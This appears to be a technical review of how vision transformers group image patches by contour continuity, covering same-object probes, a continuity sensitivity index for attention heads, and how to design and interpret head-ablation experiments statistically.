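A direct test would give a patch two possible partners, one favoured by continuity and the other by colour or distance. Suppose the central patch and the patches two places to its left and right each contain a short horizontal red dash of the same length. The right-hand dash is level with the central one and continues its line, while the left-hand dash is 6 pixels higher. Continuity therefore favours the right-hand dash, and the other cues are nearly balanced.

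Let $t$ be the activation of the central patch, $u$ that of the aligned patch on the right and $v$ that of the misaligned patch on the left. With the same-object probe, the preference for the aligned partner is

$$D = tWu^\top - tWv^\top = tW(u - v)^\top$$

If $D$ is positive, the probe favours continuity. The probe's constant cancels out, so the result does not depend on its threshold for classifying two patches as the same object.

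The experimenter could then change the colour of the right-hand dash in small steps from red towards green, so that similarity increasingly favoured the left-hand one. In another series, the right-hand dash would stay red but move farther away, which would set continuity against proximity. In a third, it would move upwards one pixel at a time. At 6 pixels both outer dashes would be equally misaligned, so $D$ should be about zero. If it were not, the network or probe would be biased towards one side. Averaging the results for each image and its mirror image would cancel this bias.

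Suppose $D$ is 2.4 when all the dashes are red and falls by 0.4 with each step of colour difference. Colour and continuity then balance after six steps. If moving the dash one patch farther away lowers $D$ by 1.2, one patch of distance has the same effect as three steps of colour. As in the experiments on people, the experimenter learns more from these slopes than from the balance point alone. The experimenter would also need to test combinations of colour and distance, because their effects may not simply add.

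Choosing how to train the probe is the hardest part. The conflict images have no correct grouping, so they cannot supply the training labels. Training on identical blobs would not teach the probe to use colour, while training on photographs might make it depend heavily on colour. Either could bias the comparison between cues. A fairer training set would contain pairs of objects that can be told apart equally reliably by continuity, colour or distance. One could also compare the results with the cosine similarity between activations, which needs no training.

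The test should cover every layer, since Li and colleagues' results with cars suggest that the strongest cue may change between layers. It should also include longer dashed lines, because three isolated dashes may be too few for the network to treat any of them as an object. If people judged the same images, the experimenter could compare how much colour difference or distance it takes to override continuity in people and in the network.

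No one seems to have published a test of competing cues for same-object grouping in a vision transformer. Doshi and colleagues varied the degree of continuity but did not make another cue favour a competing path. Other researchers have set local completion against global completion in masked autoencoders, but they measured how the network filled in an image, not which visible patches it grouped.

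## Finding attention heads that respond to continuity

A same-object probe can show that a layer contains information about grouping, but not how the network produced it. If a network detects whether two edges join, some attention head probably gives a neighbouring patch more weight when the edges join. Tartaglini and Lepori searched all 144 heads of each network for this behaviour and called the heads that show it "Gestalt continuity heads".

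### The moving-patch experiment

Each image in this experiment contains one blob instead of two. The experimenters pick a patch on the blob's boundary, called the target, and slide it along a path a few pixels at a time. At displacement $t = 0$, the piece of outline in the target joins the pieces in the patches on either side. The further $t$ is from zero in either direction, the less the pieces line up.

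At each displacement, the experimenters record the attention weights from the neighbouring patches that contain the outline (the queries) to the target patch (the key). For each head, they keep the largest of these weights. They repeat the procedure for every boundary patch in the image and average the results.

A head might attend to the target only because it is nearby or contains certain colours. To control for this, the experimenters rotate the target by 90 or 270 degrees, chosen at random, and measure attention again. At $t = 0$, the rotated target contains the same pixels and occupies the same place as the original, but the outline no longer runs smoothly through it. At other displacements, the two may match less exactly, because part of the moved square can lie outside the target's place on the fixed patch grid.

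### The continuity sensitivity index

Let $P$ be the set of boundary patches and $N(p)$ the neighbours of patch $p$ that contain the outline. If $a_{np}(t)$ is the attention from neighbour $n$ to target $p$, then

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\ \max_{n \in N(p)} a_{np}(t), \qquad S(t) = \max\left(1,\ \frac{A(t)}{A_{\text{rot}}(t)}\right)$$

where $A_{\text{rot}}(t)$ is the same average for rotated targets. $S(t)$ is the continuity sensitivity index. The outer maximum sets a floor of 1, so any ratio below 1 becomes 1. The table works through an invented head.

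| Displacement | $A(t)$, upright | $A_{\text{rot}}(t)$, rotated | Ratio | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.24 | 0.04 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 pixels | 0.09 | 0.045 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 pixels | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 1 |

When the outline is intact, the neighbours give the target six times as much attention as they give the rotated version. A misalignment of 4 pixels reduces this ratio to two, and at 8 pixels the difference disappears.

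A graph of $S(t)$ against displacement is a tuning curve, the neuroscience term for a plot of a neuron's response against a property of a stimulus. Tartaglini and Lepori found that the highest-scoring heads have bell-shaped tuning curves with a peak at zero, while the lowest-scoring heads don't. Their main example is head 10 in layer 1 of CLIP/16. The peak shows that the head's preference for the upright target is strongest where the edge meets its neighbours.

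### Which layers contain the heads

Most of the high-scoring heads are in the first four layers. They occur in roughly the same layers where the same-object probe improves. In the table, layer numbers start at 0.

| Network | High-scoring heads | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO/16 | Most numerous in layer 2 | Rises by layer 2 |
| DINOv2/14 and MAE/16 | Continue through layers 4 and 5 | Rises at these layers |
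| ImageNet/16 and ImageNet/32 | Mostly in layers 1 and 2 | Peaks around these layers |
| CLIP/16 | Mostly before layer 4 | Peaks at about the same depth |
| CLIP/32 | Some in later layers | Peaks later |

This fits the idea that the heads help build the grouping that the probe detects. But the comparison across seven networks is loose, and the early layers also do a lot of other processing. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), an earlier study by Lepori, Tartaglini and others, found a similar division in a CLIP/16 network fine-tuned on a discrimination task. Heads that attended mainly within an object were concentrated in the early layers, and heads that attended elsewhere predominated from around layer 6. The early layers may therefore do several kinds of within-object processing besides continuity.

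Tartaglini and Lepori also scored two untrained networks with the same architecture as the ImageNet ones. Every head outside the first layer scored 1, so the high scores in the trained networks' later layers come from training. Some first-layer heads scored above 1. An untrained network has learned nothing about contours, so Tartaglini and Lepori attribute these scores to the pixel-level information that the first layer receives. A high score in the first layer of a trained network is therefore weaker evidence of a learned continuity detector than the same score in layer 2.

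### Agreement across blobs, curves and photographs

To test whether the same heads respond to other images, Tartaglini and Lepori repeated the search on open curves and on ImageNet photographs of objects. Outlines supplied with the photographs showed which patches lay on an object's boundary.

For photographs, they measured only $S(0)$, because sliding a patch creates unnatural breaks in the background, so there are no tuning curves. They also tried both quarter turns and used whichever drew more attention from the neighbours. Suppose a head gives the upright patch 0.12, one rotation 0.03 and the other 0.06. Choosing a rotation at random would give a score of 4 or 2, but this rule always gives 2. The control is therefore stricter than the one for blobs and curves. However, rotating a patch also disrupts the texture of the object and the background, so a high score may not be due to the outline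 alone.

For each network, they then correlated the 144 heads' scores from one set of images with those from another. The average Pearson correlation across networks and pairs of image sets was 0.664, where 1 is perfect agreement. The published p-values range from about $10^{-42}$ to 0.0005. With 144 heads and an ordinary two-sided test, these correspond to correlations of about 0.86 and 0.29, so agreement ranged from strong to fairly weak.

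The average shows that the scores are not specific to blobs, but a few extreme heads can strongly affect a Pearson correlation. If one head scores 8 on both sets and the other 143 vary randomly between 1 and 1.2, the correlation will be close to 1 even though the scores of those 143 heads are unrelated across the sets. Rank correlations are less sensitive to extreme scores, and they were also statistically significant in every comparison, but the largest p-value (0.0106) corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21. It would be more useful to know how many heads are in the top five for both sets, since Tartaglini and Lepori chose five heads at a time for their ablations.

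### How the index can mislead

A ratio can be large even when both attention weights are tiny. Attention spread evenly over 196 patches and a summary token would give each about 0.005. A head that gives the upright target 0.004 and the rotated one 0.0005 scores 8, although the target gets less than an even share either way. A head that gives them 0.40 and 0.20 scores only 2, but the target's share of the neighbour's attention changes by 20 percentage points. The second head would probably have more effect on what the neighbour receives.

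The ratio also has an upper limit that depends on the control. Attention cannot exceed 1, so a head that gives the rotated target 0.5 cannot score above 2. This penalises heads that attend strongly to a neighbour whether or not the edges join, but more strongly when they do.

A ratio is still useful because, when attention is small and the other patches' scores stay the same, it depends only on how much the query-key match improves. An index of 8 then means that the scaled score rises by about 2.1, since $e^{2.1}$ is about 8. The index is therefore a reasonable measure of how selective a head is, but a poor measure of how much information it moves. Reporting the difference $A(0) - A_{\text{rot}}(0)$ as well would cover both.

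Because of the floor, heads that respond more strongly to broken contours get the same score as heads that ignore the outline. This happens, for example, to a head that gives the upright target 0.02 and the rotated one 0.10, a ratio of 0.2. Such a head could still help with grouping, perhaps by marking where one object ends. The logarithm of the ratio would keep this information, since it is positive for heads that respond more to joined edges, negative for those that respond more to broken ones, and zero for those that respond equally to both.

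The floor can also make random variation look like a preference. If a head's ratio is 1.5 on one image and 0.5 on another, the average is 1, but applying the floor of 1 to each image first raises the average to 1.25. Tartaglini and Lepori do not say whether they applied the floor before or after combining images.

Using only the largest attention among the neighbours makes the ratio noisier. If two neighbours normally each give the target 0.02, and chance raises one to 0.06 in the upright condition, the ratio is 3 using the maximum but 2 using the average. Noise in the rotated condition can lower the ratio just as easily, but picking the top five of 144 heads tends to select those whose scores noise has raised. Averaging over many boundary patches reduces this problem, and choosing heads on half the images and scoring them on the other half would show how much of it remains.

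The maximum does have an advantage for heads that attend in only one direction. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found four heads in layers 1 and 2 of a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches that attend to the nearest neighbour on the left, right, top or bottom. If a continuity head worked only from left to right, averaging over both neighbours would dilute its response.

In a few cases, the rotated control is not fully broken. For example, an open curve might enter a patch at the middle of its left side and leave at the middle of the bottom. After a quarter turn clockwise, it runs between the left side and the top, so it still meets the neighbour on the left. Because the measure uses the larger attention value, that one join may keep the control value high. This would make the index too low at sharp bends.

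### Continuity detectors and orientation matchers

More seriously, the quarter turn in the rotated control also makes neighbouring edges less similar in orientation, as the orientation scramble does. A head that linked patches with similar orientations would therefore get a high $S(0)$ whether or not the edges joined. Tartaglini and Lepori interpret an index of 8 as eight times more sensitivity to continuity than to pixel content or proximity, but this interpretation holds only if the rotation changes nothing relevant except continuity.

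Heads of this kind exist. Yeh and colleagues gave their 32-pixel network images of striped patterns and found a head that arranged patches by the angle and spacing of the stripes. Patches with similar angles attended to one another more. Li and colleagues, who studied how masked autoencoders fill in contours, found a head in which a patch on a line attends to distant patches along the same line. They caution that such an attention map could reflect sensitivity to shared orientation and appearance rather than contour grouping.

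The tuning curves are some evidence against this explanation. A horizontal edge moved up by 4 pixels is still horizontal, so a head that only matches orientation should give the target about the same attention, and its tuning curve should be flat. The highest-scoring heads have bell-shaped curves instead.

But sliding the target can also move part of the edge out of the patch and change how much of each colour the patch contains. Either change could weaken the response of a head that matches orientation and produce a peak at zero. The heads could also respond to both orientation and alignment. Since the ranking uses only $S(0)$, a head could rank highly without having a peaked curve.

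A better test would vary orientation and alignment independently. An experimenter could draw a short dash in each of two neighbouring patches, adapting the aligned, ladder-like and slanted paths from the experiments on people. Reuther and colleagues call these paths snakes, ladders and ropes.

| Arrangement of the dashes | Same orientation? | Does one continue the other? | Orientation matcher | Continuity detector |
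|---|---|---|---|---|
| In line, end to end (snake) | Yes | Yes | High attention | High attention |
| Parallel, side by side (ladder) | Yes | No | High attention | Low attention |
| Slanted and parallel (rope) | Yes | No | High attention | Low attention |
| End to end with a 30-degree bend | No | Yes | Lower attention | High attention |

A head might simply prefer horizontal dashes, so the experimenter should also test every arrangement after turning the whole image by 90 degrees.

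*Low Level Constraints on Dynamic Contour Path Integration* describes a similar experiment on people, in which elements appeared one after another along a path towards the centre of vision. In one condition the elements had random orientations, and in another they were all horizontal but appeared up to 1 degree of visual angle above or below the path. Using both changes in the moving-patch experiment would show how much of each head's score depends on orientation and how much on alignment.

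One could also examine the queries and keys directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents a method for splitting a head's matching process into a few interpretable components. The method has so far identified such components in large language models. On a continuity head, it might show whether the matching depends on an edge's angle, where the edge crosses the patch border, or both.

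### Similarity and proximity need separate indices

A head with a low continuity score may still play a part in grouping. A head that always attends to the patch on its left gives the target the same attention whether the target is upright or rotated, so the head scores 1. A head that attends to any patch of the same colour also scores 1, because rotation leaves the colours unchanged. The index is designed to remove the effects of position and colour, so a search for proximity or similarity heads would have to measure those effects instead.

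Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, devised an index that could help with similarity. They combined each head's query and key matrices into one matrix and split it into pairs of directions, $u_n$ and $v_n$, each pair with a strength $\sigma_n$. A patch whose activation points along $u_n$ attends to patches whose activations point along $v_n$. If the two directions are the same, patches attend to others like themselves. The index is the average cosine between the paired directions, weighted by strength:

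$$\text{similarity index} = \frac{\sum_n \sigma_n \cos(u_n, v_n)}{\sum_n \sigma_n}$$

A value of 1 means that patches attend to similar patches, 0 means that they attend to unrelated ones, and a negative value means that they attend to opposite ones. Across 16 vision transformers, Pan and colleagues found high values in early layers and generally lower ones in deeper layers, although values rose again near the end of some networks. Continuity heads are therefore most common where attention to similar patches is strongest. Comparing the two indices head by head would show whether the continuity heads are also the ones that attend to similar patches.

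Pan and colleagues' index does not identify which property the patches share. Activations also contain position, so two patches can be similar partly because they are close together. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore splits each activation into a position part and a content part. The position part is the average activation at that place in the grid over 5,000 photographs, minus the average over all places. The content part is what remains after subtracting both averages. The paper then measures how much of each head's matching comes from content with content, content with position, or position with position, and finds that heads tend to specialise in one of these.

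Proximity heads should mostly match position with position. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) reports that many heads in the lower layers have nearly the same attention pattern for every image, as position-matching heads should. Continuity should require both content and position, because a patch with a horizontal edge has to attend to the patches beside it rather than those above it. DINOv2 used more content-with-position matching than a supervised network in every layer. Its continuity heads are also in later layers than those of the ImageNet networks, although comparing so few networks is only suggestive.

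Simpler indices for similarity and proximity could follow the design of the moving-patch experiment. To measure similarity, an experimenter could keep the target in place and divide a head's attention when the target and its neighbour share a colour by its attention when they don't. To measure proximity, the experimenter could place two identical patches at different distances and divide the head's attention to the nearer one by its attention to the farther one. A head could score highly on more than one index, which would be useful to know before calling it a continuity head.

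### Attention weights do not show what a head contributes

A head that detects continuity perfectly might still have little effect on grouping, because its output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a large weight on a short vector adds little. If a head gives one patch a weight of 0.8 and that patch's value vector has length 0.1, the contribution has length 0.08. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, five times as much.

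Direction also matters because vectors pointing in different directions can partly cancel. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore measures how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the final output, for one head or for all the heads in a layer together. Applying this measure to the moving-patch images would show whether the target's contribution to its neighbours also peaks when the edges join.

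Arnold and Gröbner ranked heads by output instead of attention. They studied BEiT, a network trained to fill in hidden patches, and measured how strongly each head's output favoured one way of completing a shape over another. Most early heads showed hardly any preference. The task tested convexity, not continuity, so this finding does not contradict the continuity scores, but it is a reason not to assume that early heads with striking attention patterns have a large direct effect on the network's output. Li and colleagues also found that head rankings change with the task and the measure.

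Even if a head makes a large contribution, later layers may not use it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention patterns to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. For continuity heads, the obvious intervention is to ablate them and check whether the same-object probe performs worse.

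## Ablating the heads

Ablation tests whether grouping depends on the heads that respond to continuity. If it does, disabling these heads should make the same-object probe perform worse, mainly on images with unbroken outlines.

Ablation is needed because a head can detect a feature without measurably affecting the result. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 59 language models with heads that pick out a sentence's main auxiliary verb, such as "does". Disabling these heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentence types by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models kept perfect accuracy on familiar types.

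### Choosing a replacement

The network adds each head's contribution to the patch vectors, so an experimenter who disables a head has to put some other value in its place. The usual choices are zero, the head's average output, or its output on a different image. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, explains the difference between zero and the average by splitting a head's output into two parts. For images, this becomes

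$$o_{h,i}(x) = \mu_{h,i} + \delta_{h,i}(x)$$

where $o_{h,i}(x)$ is the output of head $h$ at patch $i$ for image $x$, $\mu_{h,i}$ is its average over a reference set of images, and $\delta_{h,i}(x)$ is the part specific to the present image.

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | The image-specific part and the average | Later layers lose a contribution that they normally receive with every image |
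| Mean ablation | $\mu_{h,i}$ | The image-specific part | Usually less, but the average may be a value that the head never produces |
| Resample ablation | $\mu_{h,i} + \delta_{h,i}(x')$ | The part specific to the present image | Later layers receive details of a different image, $x'$ |

Suppose a head outputs a single number, 12 when the outline joins and 8 when it doesn't, and the two cases are equally common. The mean is 10, so mean ablation changes the output by 2 on every image. Zeroing changes it by 12 or 8. Resampling leaves it unchanged half the time and changes it by 4 otherwise. The average squared change is 4 for mean ablation, 8 for resampling and 104 for zeroing.

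All three methods remove the information about whether the outline joins. Most of the change from zeroing comes from losing the constant 10, which carried no information about the outline but was part of every activation that later layers processed during training. The mean gives a smaller average squared change than any other fixed value, which is the main reason mean ablation is gentler. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network component.

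Zeroing is the older method. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* traces it to a 2019 study by Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig, who found that many heads in language networks could be removed with little loss of performance. For mean ablation, Tartaglini and Lepori cite a 2022 study in which Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how the language model GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

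### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can worsen a network's performance. It can delete information about the current input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" later layers, either by making the input look like a different one or by combining pieces of information that never occur together.

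They measured the second effect by looking for the fixed value that did the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. On Wang and colleagues' indirect-object task, optimal ablation of the median component of GPT-2 small did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing it, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove everything the component conveys about the input, so the extra damage from the other three methods must come from spoofing. By this measure, mean ablation overstated the median component's importance about threefold, and zeroing about ninefold.

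Evidence from vision transformers also favours mean ablation over zeroing. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied registers, which are extra vectors that don't correspond to any patch. When they replaced the registers in the Small version of DINOv3 with average registers, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images, the model's scores for classifying photographs and labelling image regions stayed within about a tenth of a point of the original. Zeroing the registers lowered classification accuracy from 62.0 to 25.4 per cent and the labelling score from 78.5 to 47.6, so zeroing alone would have suggested that the information in the registers was essential.

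Mean ablation can still reveal that a model depends on what is replaced. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the summary token with its mean, classification accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, which is chance for 1,000 classes. These experiments replaced whole vectors after every layer, so they are only indirect evidence about replacing the outputs of five heads.

Zeroing sometimes exaggerates the effect less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the five heads most important for school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance by 40.6 per cent, while mean ablation of the same heads reduced it by 36.3 per cent. Zeroing five random heads reduced it by about 6 per cent.

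Mean ablation is also less useful without a suitable average. In a pilot test for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating five heads linked to reasoning lowered a mathematics score from about 60 to about 50, but so did mean-ablating five other heads. The researchers suspected that their prompts varied too much in length and content for an average to be meaningful, and used zeroing instead. Images of blobs and curves are easier to average over because every image for a given network has the same grid of patches.

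Tartaglini and Lepori don't specify which images they averaged over, or whether they calculated a separate average for each patch position. Separate averages would preserve whatever a head usually adds at each position. A single average for the whole grid would remove this positional information, which could make it harder for the probe to use proximity.

Even natural-looking replacements can produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which Tartaglini co-wrote, illustrates this with a geometric example. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and always lies within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 away and so never occurs naturally, even though each number does. The same can happen when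 an experimenter replaces one head's output and leaves the others unchanged.

Grant and colleagues consider this difference harmless if later layers ignore it. They call it "pernicious" if it triggers computations that ordinary inputs would not, because those computations might produce the expected result for the wrong reason.

### Removing the right numbers

An ablation can also fail if the experimenter applies it in the wrong place. In a Base-size vision transformer, each head outputs 64 numbers per patch. The layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads end to end, making 768 numbers, and multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection. This mixes the heads, so no block of 64 numbers in the result belongs to a single head.

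Juli Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a program that zeroed a block of numbers after the projection instead of before it. On a word-copying task with GPT-2 small, the effects it measured for the 144 heads had almost no correlation (0.057) with the effects of correctly ablating them. The two methods' top five heads did not overlap. Tartaglini and Lepori describe replacing the outputs of the heads, which is the right intervention if their code does it before the projection.

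### The procedure

Tartaglini and Lepori repeated the following steps for each layer of their seven networks, using both blobs and curves:

1. Choose a layer to probe.
2. From all the preceding layers together, take the five heads with the highest continuity sensitivity indices.
3. Replace the outputs of these five heads with their means and let the rest of the network run normally.
4. Give the resulting activations to the probe already trained for the chosen layer.
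5. Measure the probe's accuracy on intact images and on each type of scrambled image, and compare it with the accuracy before ablation.

An example in their appendix differs slightly from step 2, because the heads they ablate for a probe at layer 4 include two in layer 4 itself. This makes sense if the probe uses layer 4's output activations, since that layer's heads contribute to them.

The set of ablated heads depends on the layer being probed. Few heads come before a probe near the start of the network, and some of the highest scores in layer 0 may reflect pixel-level information instead of learned sensitivity to contours, as they do in untrained networks. The set stops changing once the probe is past the network's five highest-scoring heads. This probably happens early in the ImageNet networks, where most high-scoring heads are in layers 1 and 2. It would happen later in DINOv2 and MAE,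 which have such heads through layers 4 and 5. The results for deeper layers are therefore mostly repeated measurements of one intervention, taken at different depths.

Ablating a head can affect the probed layer directly, by removing the head's output from the patch vectors, and indirectly, by changing the attention and outputs that later heads compute from those vectors. The measured drop includes both effects, minus any compensation by other heads.

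### Ablation drop and selectivity

Let $A$ be the probe's accuracy before ablation and $A'$ its accuracy afterwards. The ablation drops are

$$\Delta_{\text{intact}} = A_{\text{intact}} - A'_{\text{intact}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{scrambled}} = A_{\text{scrambled}} - A'_{\text{scrambled}}$$

and selectivity is the difference between them:

$$\text{selectivity} = \Delta_{\text{intact}} - \Delta_{\text{scrambled}}$$

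Rearranging the terms gives

$$\text{selectivity} = (A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{scrambled}}) - (A'_{\text{intact}} - A'_{\text{scrambled}})$$

Selectivity is therefore the amount by which ablation narrows the accuracy gap at that layer. The table gives three cases with invented numbers.

| Invented case | Intact accuracy (%) | Scrambled accuracy (%) | Drop on intact | Drop on scrambled | Selectivity |
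|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly continuity | 96 → 86 | 82 → 79 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| General damage | 96 → 76 | 82 → 62 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Improvement on scrambled images | 96 → 96 | 82 → 86 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

In the "mainly continuity" case, the accuracy gap shrinks from 14 points to 7, so the ablation removes half of the advantage that intact outlines gave the probe. In the "general damage" case, accuracy on intact images drops twice as much, but it drops just as much on images with broken outlines. The heads may have carried information about position or colour, or the ablation may have disrupted the network in some other way. A large drop is evidence of a role in continuity only if accuracy falls more on intact images than on broken ones.

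The last case shows why the drops need to be reported alongside selectivity. Here, ablating the heads does not affect grouping on intact images. Selectivity is positive only because accuracy on scrambled images improves, perhaps because the heads had been responding to false edges.

Huang found large effects without clear selectivity. Zeroing one of the five heads most important for copying words lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But zeroing these heads also impaired arithmetic. The effect on copying was only 0.139 larger than the effect on arithmetic, a difference not clearly larger than for random heads, and it shrank to 0.056 in a larger repeat of the experiment.

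Positive selectivity can also come from general damage. Guessing is right about 50 per cent of the time, so in the invented cases the probe starts 46 points above chance on intact images and 32 points above chance on scrambled ones. If an ablation halved both margins, the drops would be 23 and 16 points and selectivity would be 7, the same as in the "mainly continuity" case. We therefore need to know how selective other heads would appear in the same test.

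### Random heads from the same layers

For each probed layer, Tartaglini and Lepori also ablated 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the continuity set. In their example, two of the five continuity heads are in layer 2, one is in layer 3 and two are in layer 4, so every random set has the same distribution. Without this matching, the continuity heads might appear important just because they are early in the network, where a change can affect every later layer.

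The random sets are not free of continuity heads. Tartaglini and Lepori note that many of the networks have far more than five heads that could plausibly qualify, so some random sets probably include a few. Suppose four of the twelve heads in each of layers 2, 3 and 4 respond to continuity. The chance that a random set with the composition above contains none of them is

$$\frac{28}{66} \times \frac{8}{12} \times \frac{28}{66} \approx 0.12$$

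because 28 of the 66 possible pairs in layers 2 and 4 avoid all four continuity heads, as do 8 of the 12 heads in layer 3. About 88 per cent of the random sets would therefore contain at least one. If these heads do contribute to grouping by continuity, they would make the random sets more selective, and the comparison would understate how much the chosen heads stand out.

### Results across networks and images

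The main comparison uses blobs and shows each network at the layer where the ablation is most selective. It compares the drop in the probe's accuracy on intact blobs with the larger of the two drops on scrambled blobs. Tartaglini and Lepori report that, across the networks, accuracy falls more on intact blobs.

They also measured selectivity at every layer for blobs and curves, using rotated and shuffled patches separately. Their graphs compare these values with the interquartile range of the random sets (the middle half of the 20 values). They found that ablating the continuity heads was typically more selective than ablating random heads, "at least for 1 layer per model". A value just above this range would still be lower than about a quarter of the random sets, so it would be a fairly weak result by itself.

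The text describes these results for the networks as a group and names no exceptions. However, Tartaglini and Lepori cautiously write that ablating the continuity heads "often" affects the probe more selectively than ablating random heads, and that the heads play a role in "many of the models". The evidence that such heads exist in several kinds of network is therefore stronger than the evidence that they matter at most layers or to the same extent in each network.

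The size of the effect is easier to judge against the accuracy gap. If the gap at the probed layer were similar to the published gap for blobs, a selectivity of 3 points would be about half of the gap in DINO and a quarter in ImageNet/32. On curves, 3 points would be a smaller share of the gap in every network except CLIP/16.

Tartaglini and Lepori consider the ablation results "positive, but somewhat preliminary". They call their way of choosing heads "quite crude" and suggest that choosing a different number of heads, or choosing them separately for each layer, might reveal a larger contribution. They also expect other heads to contribute to grouping, because the probe still works fairly well on scrambled images.

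### What a drop in probe accuracy means

If the continuity heads are selective and random heads are not, the continuity heads help produce the signal that the probe detects. Huang ranks such claims from weakest to strongest: a correlation, information that a probe can decode, the effect of an intervention, a specific causal contribution, and a known mechanism. A drop after ablation is the effect of an intervention. Selectivity well above that of random heads would begin to support a specific causal contribution.

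Mean ablation would not establish the mechanism, because it removes everything a head conveys about the current image. A head that responds to joined edges might also carry information about colour or edge direction. An experimenter could test the mechanism by changing only the part of the head's output that varies with alignment.

A worse probe result after ablation would also not show that the network's own task depends on the signal. Parodi and colleagues could decode a photograph's class from individual registers, but replacing the registers with averages hardly affected classification. Similarly, ablating continuity heads in CLIP could make the same-object probe worse without making CLIP worse at matching pictures with captions.

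## Checking that an ablation result is about continuity

Tartaglini and Lepori found that ablating continuity heads usually lowers the probe's accuracy more on intact images than on scrambled ones. This could happen even if the heads had no special role in continuity, and ablation could also fail to reveal a real role. The table lists the main problems.

| Problem | Likely effect on selectivity | Remedy |
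|---|---|---|
| Reporting only the best layer | Too high | Fix the layer in advance or choose it on separate images |
| Few random sets | Uncertain in either direction | Use hundreds of random sets |
| Continuity heads in the random sets | Looks too low by comparison | Exclude high-scoring heads |
| General damage | Usually too high | Rescale the drops; match random heads for overall importance |
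| Accuracy near 100 per cent | Often too low | Measure the probe's scores as well as its accuracy |
| Redundant heads | Too low | Ablate more heads; retest the remaining heads after the ablation |

### Choosing the best layer

The main ablation graph shows each network at its most selective layer. Even if ablation had no effect on continuity, selectivity would vary by chance from layer to layer, and the highest of twelve values would usually be above zero. If the values were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would average about 3.3 points.

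The comparison with random heads has the same problem. By chance alone, a set of heads beats the upper quartile of the random sets about one time in four. The probability of doing so in at least one of twelve independent layers is

$$1 - 0.75^{12} \approx 0.97$$

But the layers are not independent. Deeper probes often measure the effect of ablating the same five heads, each layer's activations carry over much of the previous layer's, and every layer is tested on the same images. The probability would be 68 per cent if the twelve layers provided only as much independent information as four, and 25 per cent if their results were perfectly correlated.

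The strength of the evidence from all seven networks depends heavily on this correlation. Suppose that every network beats the upper quartile in at least one layer. If chance results in different networks are independent, such a result would occur by luck about 80 per cent of the time with independent layers, 7 per cent with the equivalent of four independent layers, and less than 0.01 per cent with perfectly correlated layers. Tartaglini and Lepori do not report how closely the layers are correlated, so such a result could be almost worthless or very strong evidence.

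The simplest remedy is to choose the layer before running the ablation, such as the one where the probe is most accurate on intact images. Another is to choose the layer on half the images and measure selectivity on the other half. Huang split the test examples this way to choose heads in GPT-2 small, and the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974).

Choosing a layer on some images and scoring it on others removes luck that comes from the images, but some layers may be unusually sensitive to any ablation. The experimenter should therefore treat each random set the same way, finding its most selective layer on the first half of the images and scoring that layer on the second. This also accounts for the correlation between layers without having to estimate it.

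### Using enough random sets

If $R$ is the number of random sets and $b$ is the number that score at least as high as the continuity heads, the rank p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{R + 1}$$

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A result just above the upper quartile has five random sets above it, which gives a p-value of 6/21, or about 0.29.

Testing seven networks also requires a correction for multiple tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so even a set that beat all 20 random sets would have a corrected p-value of 0.33. Getting below 0.05 would require at least 140 random sets per network.

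There are usually enough heads for this. In the earlier example, with four continuity heads in each of layers 2, 3 and 4, 28 × 8 × 28 = 6,272 matched sets avoid all twelve. But if all five ablated heads are in one layer, the other seven heads form only 21 sets of five, too few for a strict test.

Excluding continuity heads from the random sets can make a large difference. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an extreme example from a language model. Ablating a group of 443 heads removed 97.1 per cent of the behaviour under test. Ablating a layer-matched control set removed 90.5 per cent, but that set shared 222 heads with the group. A control set of the same size with no shared heads removed only 2.9 per cent.

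Huang measured each head once and averaged the results in different combinations, which gave 1,000 random sets with little computation. This method would be less suitable for continuity heads if they compensate for one another, because ablating heads separately doesn't measure the effect of removing five together.

### General damage and ceilings

General damage can produce positive selectivity because a probe that starts with higher accuracy can lose more. For example, if an ablation removed 20 per cent of DINOv2's published above-chance accuracy on both intact and scrambled blobs, intact accuracy would fall by 9.7 points and scrambled accuracy by 7.4, giving a selectivity of 2.3 points.

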